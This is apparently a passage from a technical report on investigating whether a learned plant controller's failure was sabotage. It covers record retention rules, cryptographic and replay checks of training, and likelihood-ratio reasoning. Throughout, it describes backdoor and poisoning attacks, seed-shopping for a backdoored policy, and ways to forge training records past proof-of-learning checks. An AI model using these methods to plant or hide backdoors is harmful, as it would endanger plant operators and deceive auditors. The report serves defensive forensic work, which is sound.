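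The fuller set adds all training steps and the order in which the policy learned from them. It also records each command both as the policy sent it and as the simulator carried it out, and each reward both as the reward code calculated it and as the policy received it. With a thousand intermediate models, all this comes to a little over 310 GB if the policy learns from each step once.

The fuller set also includes 20 sibling policies, trained the same way as the original but with different seeds. They take up only 80 MB, and investigators could test them immediately after a failure to see how often the same bad command arises by chance. But they require 20 extra training runs, so they make sense mainly for controllers that train quickly or could do serious harm.

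In both sets, the owner would keep the records as long as the policy, or any later version trained from it, is in service. Deleting them after a fixed period would be a mistake, because a rare state may not occur for years.

### What grid operators must keep

Current rules cover the operation of control systems much better than the training of learned controllers. In North America, NERC writes mandatory security standards for the electricity grid, and the US energy regulator, FERC, approves them for the United States. NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires grid companies to log successful logins, failed logins and other failed access attempts, and malicious code on their more important control systems. One stated purpose is to help investigate incidents.

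The companies must keep these logs for at least 90 days on high-impact systems and on medium-impact systems at control centres. They must also keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years, but that evidence can be a report showing that the system is set to keep logs for 90 days, rather than the old logs themselves.

A company that keeps login records for 90 days may delete them before a rare-state failure occurs. Suppose someone uses a stolen password to alter a policy on the day it enters service, and the failing state occurs on one day in a thousand. There is a 91% chance that the state will not occur in the first 90 days, and by the time it does, the company may have deleted the record of the login.

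The rule also covers the wrong computers for this purpose. NERC's *CIP-007-7*, the successor to the current standard, places duties on organisations including grid operators, generator owners and distribution companies, but not on the suppliers that might train their controllers. It keeps the same two retention periods. FERC approved a slightly corrected text in March 2026, together with ten other standards, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), and the new versions take effect in 2028.

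Companies can claim an exception if a system cannot do what a requirement demands. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves this exception without anyone outside knowing, so it ordered NERC to develop clear criteria and mandatory reporting. The exception could matter for learned controllers because a supplier might sell one as a sealed unit that the grid company cannot configure to keep logs.

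Of the grid rules, those on new software come closest to covering training records. Ferris (2024), in *Software Integrity*, a presentation for the body that monitors compliance in Texas, explains that companies must verify who supplied a piece of software and that it arrived intact. His examples of checks include hashes and digital signatures. If a policy file counts as software under this rule, the company would have a reason to keep the hash listed in the table's last row. But this check, like the hash comparison described earlier, would not reveal poisoning during training.

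According to FERC, separate supply-chain standards require a security plan for the hardware, software and services that grid companies buy. The first of four objectives is software integrity and authenticity. FERC has since ordered NERC to revise those standards, which would be an opportunity to ask for training records.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both suppliers and operators. The logging, documentation and retention duties that could apply to a plant controller cover only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. In the Act's 2024 wording, these include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller that only saves energy in an office building could well fall outside this category.

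High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*).

It is less clear whether this duty extends to training. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes current logging practice as recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, all of which concern operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets Article 12 more broadly. It recommends tracking experiments so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour back to the training data, and giving each training run a unique number so that they can reconstruct how the model was made. The broader interpretation would help investigators,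 but Article 12 refers to the system's functioning and does not mention training runs, so a supplier could reasonably argue that operating logs are enough.

Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring training records. As adopted in 2024, Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that describes the training methods, the origin of the data and the test results. Article 18 requires suppliers to keep it for ten years, which is long enough for most rare states to occur. However, a description of the training data is not enough to count visits to the failing region, and the Act does not require records of seeds, individual training steps or intermediate models. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and operators to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

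Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, suppliers must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A supplier that retrained the tank's controller overnight and overwrote the old policy could easily break that rule.

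Most of these duties do not apply yet. The documentation, logging and retention duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text from the Council of the EU sets the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. It is less clear whether incident reporting is also postponed, because Article 73 is in a different chapter but applies only to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk.

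Older products may stay exempt for longer. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A controller first sold in 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting them. How long would depend largely on whether retraining the policy counts as a significant change, since retraining might completely change the behaviour while leaving the hardware and code the same.

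### What the joint guidance recommends

The joint guidance of December 2025 is specifically about AI in industrial plants, but it is voluntary. CISA and its partners recommend logging the inputs, outputs and timestamps of AI components so that investigators can trace the decisions. They also recommend that the logs distinguish the AI system from human users and other machines. For the tank, this would help show whether the policy or an operator opened the valve.

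The guidance on training is mainly about control of the data. Under it, plant owners should know where their training data are stored, who can view or change them, and how suppliers use them. Following this advice would produce some of the access records in the minimum set. The guidance sets no retention period and contains no recommendation to preserve the training run itself.

It also advises owners to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. According to CISA, the minimum contents of such a list are the same for AI as for other software. Investigators could use the list to help find other products that contain a compromised learning library, but they could not learn from it which data or rewards had shaped the policy.

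CISA and its partners recommend that owners use contracts to obtain details of a product's AI features. An owner could use the same contract to require the minimum set of records. The supplier could hand them over with the controller or, to protect trade secrets, deposit them with a third party. These terms would be much easier to negotiate before buying the controller than after a failure.

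## How can an investigator know that the records are genuine?

The person who poisoned a controller's training may also have written its records. An engineer who slipped false entries into the tank's operating logs could delete those entries from the archived copy. A supplier hiding sabotage after the overflow could train a clean controller and hand over its training log instead. Investigators who tested the data, reward code and simulator would then get correct results, but for a training run that didn't produce the sabotaged controller.

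An investigator needs to know whether anyone changed the records after making them, and whether the records were true to begin with. Cryptographic checks can detect later changes with little computation. Checking that the records were originally true usually requires repeating some of the training.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash reveals any later change to a file unless the attacker can replace the hash too. If the supplier keeps the training log and its hash in the same folder, someone who edits the log can calculate a new hash to match. The plant's owner should therefore receive the hashes during training. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, takes 32 bytes, so hashes for a thousand intermediate models take only 32 KB.

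A digital signature shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification applies this to trained models. The supplier signs a list of hashes that covers every file in the model, so nobody can swap a file unnoticed. The same method works for a dataset, but the signature doesn't show whether the data was already poisoned when it was signed. A thief who has the supplier's secret key can also produce a valid signature.

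Another specification, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), deals with how software was built. The build service issues a statement, called provenance, that links the finished program to its source code. At the strictest build level, the service must keep its signing key away from the people whose software it builds. Provenance for the tank's simulator would make it much harder to hide a malicious change made only during the build, but it would not expose one in the source code.

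A supplier can write any date on a file it signs. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority, which receives the file's hash, adds the time and signs both, usually under the internet standard RFC 3161. If the tank's training log has a timestamp from two years before the overflow, nobody wrote the log to explain the overflow. But a dishonest supplier could prepare a true log and a false, clean one, get timestamps for both, and later produce whichever suited it.

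An append-only log makes this harder. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, changing or removing an early record changes every later hash. If the owner registers one log before training starts and receives its latest hash every million steps, the supplier cannot rewrite the history or substitute another log later. When several customers rely on one log, they should compare their latest hashes, because the supplier could show each of them a different version.

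An unbroken log can still contain entries that were false when the supplier made them. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes this point about companies that fine-tune language models for clients. Such a company might skip some of the work and invent plausible records, and a valid hash would not show that the training took place.

### Repeating part of the training

The most direct check is to train the controller again from the recorded starting point and see whether the same network results. For longer runs, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed spot checks. The trainer saves the network's parameters every k steps and records the data and settings used in between. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next k steps, and accepts the record if

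d(W, W′) < δ

where W is the next saved copy, W′ is the verifier's result, d is the distance between them, and δ is a tolerance for small differences between computers. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest updates, because the researchers expected a forger to need big jumps.

The protocol was designed to settle who owns a model. Someone who stole a network would have to invent a training history for it, and the early tests suggested that this would take at least as much work as real training.

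*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this was wrong. Its attack fabricated a series of saved copies very close together, then altered the training data until each repeated step hardly moved the network. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that a verifier could stop this attack by requiring more frequent copies and a tighter tolerance.

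They then found a simpler forgery. The forger picks a starting network, places false copies along a straight line between it and the stolen one, and claims a learning rate so small that training barely changes anything. The claimed data can be random. Every update is smaller than δ, so the forgery passes even if the verifier checks all of them, and it requires almost no computation. Another of their attacks fools a verifier who checks only the largest updates, by making those updates genuine and keeping the false ones small.

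Fang and colleagues also tried making the tolerance proportional to the size of each update. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop others.

A saboteur at the supplier has an easier task than a thief, because they already have the real history and need to hide only a small part of it. They could replace a poisoned batch in the records with an innocent batch that would have changed the network almost identically. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods for making this swap leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal differences between computers' results, so a careful verifier can detect them.

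An exact substitute would leave no error. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding one is infeasible when the data must be valid, as with images whose pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Plant readings can take many more values, so exact substitutes could be easier to find for a controller. The false readings would still have to satisfy the tank's water balance and match any copy of the log the plant had kept.

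Spot checks can easily miss a small alteration. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who repeats 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of picking the false one if there is only one, and a 41% chance of picking at least one if there are ten. If the tank's supplier kept a thousand intermediate models and ten of the intervals between them were false, investigators would have to repeat about 260 intervals for a 95% chance of including a false one. They could do better by starting with the interval in which the bad command first appeared.

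The provider should not know in advance which steps the auditor will repeat, so in ReplayAudit the provider seals all the records before the auditor picks steps at random. Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step run in which they had planted two false reports and a skipped update. The random audit caught one false report, which gave the size of an update as zero when repeating the step gave about 0.085. The audit stopped at that point, and separate checks caught the other false report and the skipped update.

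### Checking which data trained a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, called Proof-of-Training-Data. The trainer has to show that the declared data, and no other data, produced the model. To do this, the trainer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings and intermediate models.

The protocol begins by taking most of the random choices away from the trainer. The random seed depends on the data:

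s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training samples, r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, and ∘ joins the pieces. The seed determines the initial network and the order of the samples. Changing a single bit of one sample produces an unrelated order, so the trainer cannot design a sample to have a particular effect at a particular moment.

The second idea is that a network fits the samples it has just seen unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this as

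M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out samples) − (loss on d)

where W is a saved copy of the network and d is a sample. If the network really trained on d just before the trainer saved W, M should usually have jumped.

The verifier then works through the transcript:

1. Check that the last saved copy is the delivered model.
2. Recalculate the seed from the data, and use it to check the initial network and the sample order.
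3. Test about 1% of the samples in each segment of training for the expected jump in M.
4. Look for sudden changes in the loss on held-out data, and for unusually large changes in the network between saved copies.
5. Retrain every suspicious segment, along with a few chosen at random, and compare the results with the saved copies.

The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training, not counting the retraining in the last step. Choi and colleagues tried the protocol mainly on GPT-2, a small language model, and divided its training into 18 segments. The table shows the four attacks they simulated.

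| Attack | What the trainer falsifies | How the verifier can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the data that trained the second network before the join | The network changes abruptly at the join and shows no memory of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Fills the gap between two networks with invented copies | The invented copies have not memorised the claimed data |
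| Data addition | Trains on extra data and leaves them out of the transcript | The network changes unusually much, and retraining gives a different result |
| Data subtraction | Lists data that the network never saw | Too few of the listed samples show the jump in M |

The protocol detected an addition of 5% to a single segment when the extra data came from a different source. Poisoning can be far smaller, as it was in the SleeperNets tests. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can go undetected, so their protocol cannot yet find an inserted backdoor.

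### Why two honest computers disagree

A forged record can pass if its differences from the recomputed values stay within the tolerance δ, so a verifier would prefer to demand an exact match. Rounding makes this difficult, as the previous section showed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of mismatches. Some processors calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Some replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero. Different processors can also generate different random numbers from the same seed. The "deterministic mode" in common training software makes results repeatable on one machine, but not across different types of machine.

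One remedy is to force every machine to calculate in the same way. Donaghy and colleagues at the computing company Gensyn wrote a library that fixes the order and rounding of each operation. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the numbers are the same however the machines share the work. They used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, and report that anyone can repeat a training step exactly on an ordinary computer. Training was about five times slower than with optimised conventional software.

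Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, instead record how the trainer's machine rounded. The trainer's and auditor's machines both calculate with extra digits and then round, which removes most differences. Occasionally a result falls so close to a rounding boundary that one machine would round up and the other down, so the trainer records in advance which way its machine rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. This gave identical networks on three types of graphics processor, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

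The rounding records can be large. If the policy for the tank has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, or about a million parameters, the method would store roughly 800 bytes a step at 1.6 bits per intermediate result. A billion steps would take about 800 GB before compression. A dishonest trainer could also choose some of the roundings to favour one outcome. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a backdoor of their choice this way, because they would still have to use the agreed data and settings, but the paper leaves a full analysis to future work.

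The third option is to use the same type of machine. With matching processors and software, Xia and colleagues exactly repeated 2,100 training steps on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Preparing for this made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13–50% slower. After ten years of service, a plant may no longer find the original processors. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this problem by exactly reproducing the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA graphics processors on an ordinary processor. The remaining operations would have to match too.

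Exact replay also makes a dispute easier to settle. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the trainer and the auditor each arrange the hashes of their saved networks in a tree, so that one hash at the top covers them all. If the top hashes differ, they compare hashes further down until they find the first saved network that differs. With a thousand saved networks, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge or outside expert then has to repeat only one interval of training.

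### Replaying the simulator as well

A controller that learns in a simulator has no fixed dataset to hash beforehand, because its own actions determine its training data. Choi and colleagues state that, for this reason, their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning. A verifier has to replay both the learner and the simulator, including the simulator's random disturbances and the order in which parallel simulations finished, or the replay will probably diverge from the original run.

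With a full training log, investigators can check the simulator and the learner separately. They can give the simulator each recorded state and command and see whether it returns the recorded next state. They can also start from a saved policy, repeat the learning with the recorded steps, and see whether the policy issues the recorded commands and learning produces the next saved policy. Because both checks use recorded data, a small error in one part doesn't affect the other. This division is an inference from how training works. The log must contain the simulator's complete internal state, or enough information to rebuild it, because the tank policy's 35 readings may leave out something that affects the next step.

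These checks would catch some of the earlier attacks but not all of them. If malware on the training computer altered the rewards after each episode, as in SleeperNets, repeating the learning with the original rewards would produce a different policy. If the simulator contained Daze, its own code would produce the skipped steps and random commands, so an exact replay would reproduce them and the log would pass the check. To detect Daze, investigators would also need to compare the simulator with one they trusted.

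### Testing a policy against a dataset

If the supplier has lost its records or refuses to share them, investigators may still be able to test whether a policy was trained on a particular dataset. *ORL-AUDITOR*, by Du, Chen and colleagues, describes such a test for policies trained entirely on logged data. The test was meant for owners who suspect that someone has copied their data. It needs only the dataset and a way to send readings to the policy and see its actions.

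The auditor first uses the dataset to train a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of an action. The auditor then trains several "shadow" policies on the same data with different random starting points. The suspect policy and the shadow policies all receive states from the dataset, and the critic rates the actions they choose. If the suspect policy's ratings fall within the range of the shadow policies' ratings under a statistical test, the auditor concludes that the suspect policy learned from the same data.

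Du and colleagues report accuracy above 95% and a false-positive rate below 2.88% on several tasks. Accuracy stayed above 85% when the suspect policies used techniques designed to hide their training data. The test detected fewer copies when strong random noise was added to their actions, but the noise also made those policies perform worse.

For the tank, a clearly negative result would suggest that the controller was not trained on the logs the supplier handed over. A positive result would be less informative. If the controller had learned from the genuine logs plus a few hundred false entries, it would probably behave almost normally in most of the genuine states and pass the test. ORL-Auditor can help reveal that the whole dataset was replaced, but is poorly suited to finding a small number of false entries.

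### Poison that survives a correct replay

Genuine records and an exact replay do not rule out sabotage, because an attacker can work within the recorded procedure. The simplest way is to poison the data before anyone hashes them. The audit by Xia and colleagues does not cover this attack. If the operating logs come from the tank's owner, the owner can hash them before handing them over and keep the hash, which would expose any entries that the supplier added. Detecting entries that somebody falsified earlier at the plant would require the other checks, such as comparison with independent instruments.

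An attacker can also leave every sample unchanged and choose the order in which the network sees them. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chosen order steered training toward the result the attacker wanted. They block this for a fixed dataset by making the seed depend on the data, but the trainer still picks r, a 32-bit number that also determines the seed, which allows about 4.3 billion seeds.

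If a controller trains quickly, the freedom to choose its random seed could be enough for a saboteur. Suppose one seed in a hundred produces a policy that opens the tank's valve at 3.1 metres, 40 litres a second and 68°C. A saboteur who trained 300 policies would have a 95% chance of getting at least one like that, and could release it with truthful records. Investigators who retrained with new seeds would see the failure in about one copy in a hundred and would reasonably blame bad luck. The owner can prevent this by choosing the seed after the supplier has committed to the data, code and settings, and by accepting only the policy from that run. If neither side trusts the other, the seed can come from a public source of random numbers. If training uses a simulator, the seed should also determine the starting states and disturbances.

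The same precaution works against the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a network's fixed random numbers. The verifier should regenerate those numbers from the owner's seed, as the previous section described, because reusing the recorded ones would reproduce the backdoored network.

Finally, someone can change the policy after the recorded run has ended. The hash comparison described earlier reveals such a change unless the supplier made it before recording the final hash. In that case, investigators would have to repeat the last interval of training. Choi and colleagues warn that their checks, which allow for differences between computers, can miss small edits to a network, whereas an exact replay would expose them. Legitimate changes also need records. If an engineer compresses the policy to fit the plant's hardware or trains it further on site, the log should include the hashes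 before and after, along with the program and data used, so that someone else can repeat that step.

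## How much evidence is needed before a failure is called sabotage?

Once investigators have genuine records and test results, whether to call the failure sabotage depends on how plausible sabotage was before the tests and how much better it explains the results than an accident does. It also depends on what the owner wants to do next. A 1% chance of sabotage may justify taking a controller out of service, but a public accusation requires a much higher probability.

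### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists weigh evidence by comparing explanations in pairs. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for criminal cases in England and Wales, tells experts to consider how probable their findings would be if each explanation were true. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

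LR = P(findings if sabotage) / P(findings if accident)

If sabotage would produce a certain test result 80% of the time and an accident would produce it 8% of the time, the ratio is 10. To find out how likely sabotage now is, an investigator also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the test = prior odds × LR

With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 10 raises the odds of sabotage only to 1 to 100.

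People often mistake the likelihood ratio for the odds that an explanation is true, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Under the Regulator's guidance, experts should report only the ratio and leave the wider judgement to the court, which hears evidence they do not. NIST makes the same division in its material on European forensic guidance. After a plant failure, the owner would usually have to make the wider judgement long before any court did.

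There are no confirmed cases of sabotage in learned controllers from which to estimate prior odds, so the odds of 1 to 1,000 used below are an assumption. If investigators already knew that an intruder had been inside the supplier's network during training, 1 to 20 might be more reasonable.

### Twenty clean retrainings

Suppose investigators retrain the tank's controller 20 times with every suspect ingredient replaced by a trusted one, and the valve behaves properly in all 20 copies. They compare two explanations. One is a planted backdoor, which they assume never returns when the ingredients are clean. The other is a natural failure (here, undertraining or an unlucky seed), which could return in any run.

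If the failure was planted, all 20 runs will be clean. If it was natural, the probability that all 20 are clean depends on how often it returns. That probability is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, if it returns in 30% of runs, and 0.95^20, or about 0.36, if it returns in 5%.

| How often a natural failure returns | Probability of 20 clean runs | Likelihood ratio for planting | Odds of planting, starting from 1 to 1,000 |
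|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of runs | 0.0008 | 1,250 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 15% of runs | 0.039 | 26 | 1 to 39 |
| 5% of runs | 0.36 | 2.8 | 1 to 360 |

The same 20 results could therefore leave the probability of planting at 56% or at 0.3%. On the Regulator's verbal scale, a ratio of 1,250 means the findings are "very much more probable" if the failure was planted, while a ratio of 2.8 does not help to choose between the explanations. If a natural failure returns in 5% of runs, the investigators would need about 135 clean runs to reach even odds of planting.

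The result also assumes that a planted failure never returns, so one bad copy out of 20 would rule out planting. That is too strict, because a clean copy could open the valve in the same state by accident. If a planted failure has a 1% chance of reappearing in each copy, one bad copy in 20 still favours planting by a factor of about 24 when natural failures return 30% of the time. When natural failures return 5% of the time, one bad copy slightly favours a natural failure.

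### How well anyone knows the recurrence rate

Investigators should measure the recurrence rate, because the strength of the evidence depends heavily on it. They could take a clean controller, use a guided search to find a rare state in which it fails, and retrain it with new seeds to see how often that failure returns. If it returned in 6 of 20 retrained copies, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. Across that interval, the likelihood ratio for the tank could range from 13 to more than six million.

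*What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that experts should report this kind of sampling uncertainty, and rejects ratios based on personal probabilities. The Regulator's guidance is more permissive. An expert with only limited data can give the ratio to the nearest order of magnitude. An expert with only experience can describe the strength of the evidence in words, but must say that the description rests on experience, and nobody should convert the words back into a number. The Regulator also considers ratios above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation without a relevant, high-quality dataset. No such dataset exists for failed plant controllers, so an investigator could not currently justify a ratio of 1,250.

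Natural failures do not all return at the same rate. Suppose that half of them return in 30% of runs and half in 5%. The probability of 20 clean runs is then the average of 0.0008 and 0.36, which is about 0.18, and the likelihood ratio is 5.6. An investigator who used the average rate of 17.5% would get a ratio of 47, more than eight times too high. The failures that seldom return account for nearly all of the 0.18, so the investigator needs to know how common they are.

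### When an accident gives the same result

The calculation so far leaves out the possibility of an accidental fault in one of the replaced ingredients, such as a mistyped drain rate in the original simulator. Switching to trusted ingredients removes an accidental fault as well as sabotage, so 20 clean runs have a probability of 1 under either explanation. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1, and the test doesn't change their odds.

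With more than two explanations, investigators can give each a starting weight, multiply it by the probability of the findings under that explanation, and divide by the sum of these products. The starting weights in this table are invented. They correspond to 1,000 natural failures and 100 accidental faults in the data, reward code or simulator for every planted failure.

| Explanation | Starting weight | Probability afterwards, if natural failures return in 30% of runs | Probability afterwards, if they return in 5% of runs |
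|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Undertraining or an unlucky seed | 1,000 | 0.8% | 78% |
| Accidental fault in a replaced ingredient | 100 | 98% | 22% |

With a 30% recurrence rate, including the third explanation, an honest mistake, lowers the probability of planting from 56% to 1%. The retraining nearly rules out undertraining, but almost all the probability moves to an honest mistake. A report that compared planting only with undertraining would greatly overstate the probability of planting, even though its comparison of the two would be correct.

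The Regulator's guidance allows for several pairs of explanations, provided that the two in each pair cannot both be true. "Poorly trained" and "poisoned" would not qualify, because a policy can be both in the same state. Investigators could instead compare "poisoning contributed to the command" with "nobody poisoned the training".

Under the guidance, experts should also take account of the other side's version of events. If there isn't one, they can substitute a plausible alternative, but they must say so and offer to revise their conclusion later. For the tank, this means asking the supplier what might have gone wrong. Its engineers may know about a mistyped drain rate or a late change to the finished policy that an outsider wouldn't think of.

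### Counting the same evidence twice

Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios of two findings only if the findings are independent under each explanation. Otherwise they have to use

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

Suppose the map of the tank's failing region shows a neat box, which favours planting by a factor of 10. A scanner then flags the policy, and its published error rates suggest a factor of 20. Multiplying the two gives 200, but the scanner may be reacting to the same box. If it flags 90% of planted boxes and 60% of accidental ones, it adds a factor of only 1.5, and the combined ratio is 15. The Regulator warns against treating overlapping evidence as independent, which it calls double-counting.

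Investigators can also count evidence twice through the prior odds. If they set those odds at 1 to 20 because an intruder had broken into the supplier's network, they cannot later present the break-in as new evidence.

Findings can also depend on one another because an analyst knows about other evidence in the case. An analyst who has heard that the police suspect a former employee may read an ambiguous log entry as incriminating, and the entry then appears to confirm the suspicion. Under the Regulator's guidance, experts should see only the information they need for their task. For example, the person who judges whether a retrained copy fails doesn't need to know which ingredients went into it.

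### Three cases that investigators first got wrong

People have blamed sabotage for ordinary industrial failures and have also missed real sabotage. In each of the three cases below, none of which involved a learned controller, people drew a conclusion the evidence could not support.

On 10 November 2011 a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that someone using a Russian internet address had broken into a water district's control system and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. The press reported this as possibly the first successful cyberattack on American infrastructure. According to RFE/RL, the hackers were also alleged to have stolen passwords a vendor kept for its customers. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), a bulletin from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, rejected these claims 13 days later. The team had visited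 the site with the FBI's cooperation, interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and collected logs. It said that the first report had used raw, unconfirmed data. It found no evidence of an intrusion, but still did not know why the pump had failed.

The Associated Press (2011) explained the Russian address. Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system, was on a family holiday in Russia in June when the district phoned and asked him to look at some data, so he logged in from there. When the pump failed five months later, a repairman found the login in the records, and nobody called Mimlitz about it. The login seemed almost impossible to explain without an attack only because investigators had not considered that Mimlitz might have been travelling.

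The Oldsmar, Florida, case is less settled. On 5 February 2021 an employee at the city's water plant saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used to control acidity, rise from 100 to 11,000 parts per million, and quickly changed it back. The county sheriff blamed "a bad actor". On 11 February, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021) announced a warning to other sites, issued jointly with the FBI and two other bodies. In the warning, the four bodies stated as fact that unidentified people had gained unauthorized access. ProPublica reported that the mayor told the city council there was "no question" of a breach.

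Two years later, the FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*. ABC Action News quotes the city's former manager as saying that the FBI had concluded the attack "didn't happen", and that investigators assumed the employee who corrected the setting had caused the change. The FBI made neither claim in its own statement, and the sheriff's office said the case was still open.

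The figure of 11,000 could have been a typing error. CyberScoop reports that the water industry's information-sharing centre suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 and failed to delete two zeros. An attacker could also have chosen 11,000, so the figure was weaker evidence of an attack than it looked. A remote login earlier that day added little, because staff often connected remotely.

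The opposite mistake occurred at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia. In June 2017 a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. E&E News reported that specialists from the controller's manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it on site and in a laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted but shut down again in August, and investigators then found Triton, malware designed to take control of the safety equipment.

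Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the second shutdown, later said that the first inquiry had included a mechanical and engineering analysis but not a cybersecurity one. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that he considered this a missed opportunity to identify the attackers. The intruders affected one controller in June and six in August, and each outage lasted about a week.

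A clean engineering test was weak evidence against an attack, since well-hidden malware could easily leave the hardware looking normal. The Regulator's guidance helps experts avoid uninformative tests like this. Before running a test, the expert estimates how probable each possible result would be under each explanation. If the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 whatever the result, the test cannot distinguish the explanations, and the expert should tell the client so before the client pays for it.

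### What would count as evidence of intent

To separate sabotage from an honest mistake, investigators need evidence about what people did. In the table above, the odds of planting versus an accidental fault were 1 to 100 both before and after the retraining. The invented figures below show how quickly further evidence can shift those odds.

Suppose investigators find the wrong drain rate in the simulator's code and discover that nobody approved the change. Unauthorized edits are suspicious, but engineers also skip approval when they are in a hurry. In the edit history, 30 of the last 600 honest changes, or 5%, had no approval. If 90% of saboteurs would have avoided the approval process, the likelihood ratio is 18, and the odds of sabotage rise from 1:100 to about 1:6.

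Next they find that someone deleted the log entry for the edit. Concealment is often better evidence than the edit itself, because honest engineers seldom have a reason to hide their work. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders deleted their tools from the plant's workstations once they realised investigators had noticed them. However, logs also disappear on schedule, which the grid rules allow after 90 days, and an engineer who discovered the mistake after the overflow might have deleted the entry out of fear for their job. Suppose half of saboteurs who made an unapproved edit would delete the record, and 10% of honest engineers in the same position would too. The deletion then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 5, to 0.9 to 1, which is still slightly worse than even.

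A trigger that matches what a particular outsider can do is also evidence of sabotage. Suppose the wrong drain rate applies only while a certain maintenance code is set, an outside contractor can set this code remotely, and somebody set it on the night of the overflow. An attacker would want a trigger they control, whereas a mistyped number would normally apply all the time. But an engineer might have added a temporary drain rate for maintenance tests and forgotten to remove it. If the match is ten times as probable under sabotage as without it, the odds of sabotage become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

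Investigators should be careful with a match between a trigger and a possible saboteur if they notice it only after finding the trigger. Nearly every reading in a plant can be influenced by someone, whether an operator, a contractor or a neighbouring site that sends water. If ten different triggers would each have looked like some outsider's work, finding one of them is much less surprising than it seems. Investigators can make a fairer comparison by counting the plant's inputs that an outsider can control and estimating how often an accidental failure would depend on one of them.

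The Triton malware left clearer evidence of intent than a poisoned policy probably would. According to E&E News, its makers tailored it to the model and firmware version of the plant's safety controllers, and it let them read and rewrite the code. Nobody writes such a program by accident, but sabotage of a learned controller might consist of one changed number in a simulator that engineers edit every week.

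Even when the evidence is strong, an expert witness should describe the act and leave the judge or jury to decide whether it was sabotage. The Regulator's example is an expert who can testify that someone was struck but should not call it a criminal assault. In the tank case, the expert could testify that someone altered the drain rate so that it was wrong only while the maintenance code was set, and then deleted the record.

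### Traces that point to the wrong person

A trace that points to a particular group may be unrelated to the failure under investigation. E&E News reports that evidence at Petro Rabigh initially seemed to implicate Iran, because a hacking group that analysts link to the Iranian government had probed the plant's networks. The security company FireEye later connected the Triton intrusion to a research institute in Moscow. The plant had more than one intruder, as well as other malware of unknown origin, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone planted the Iranian traces.

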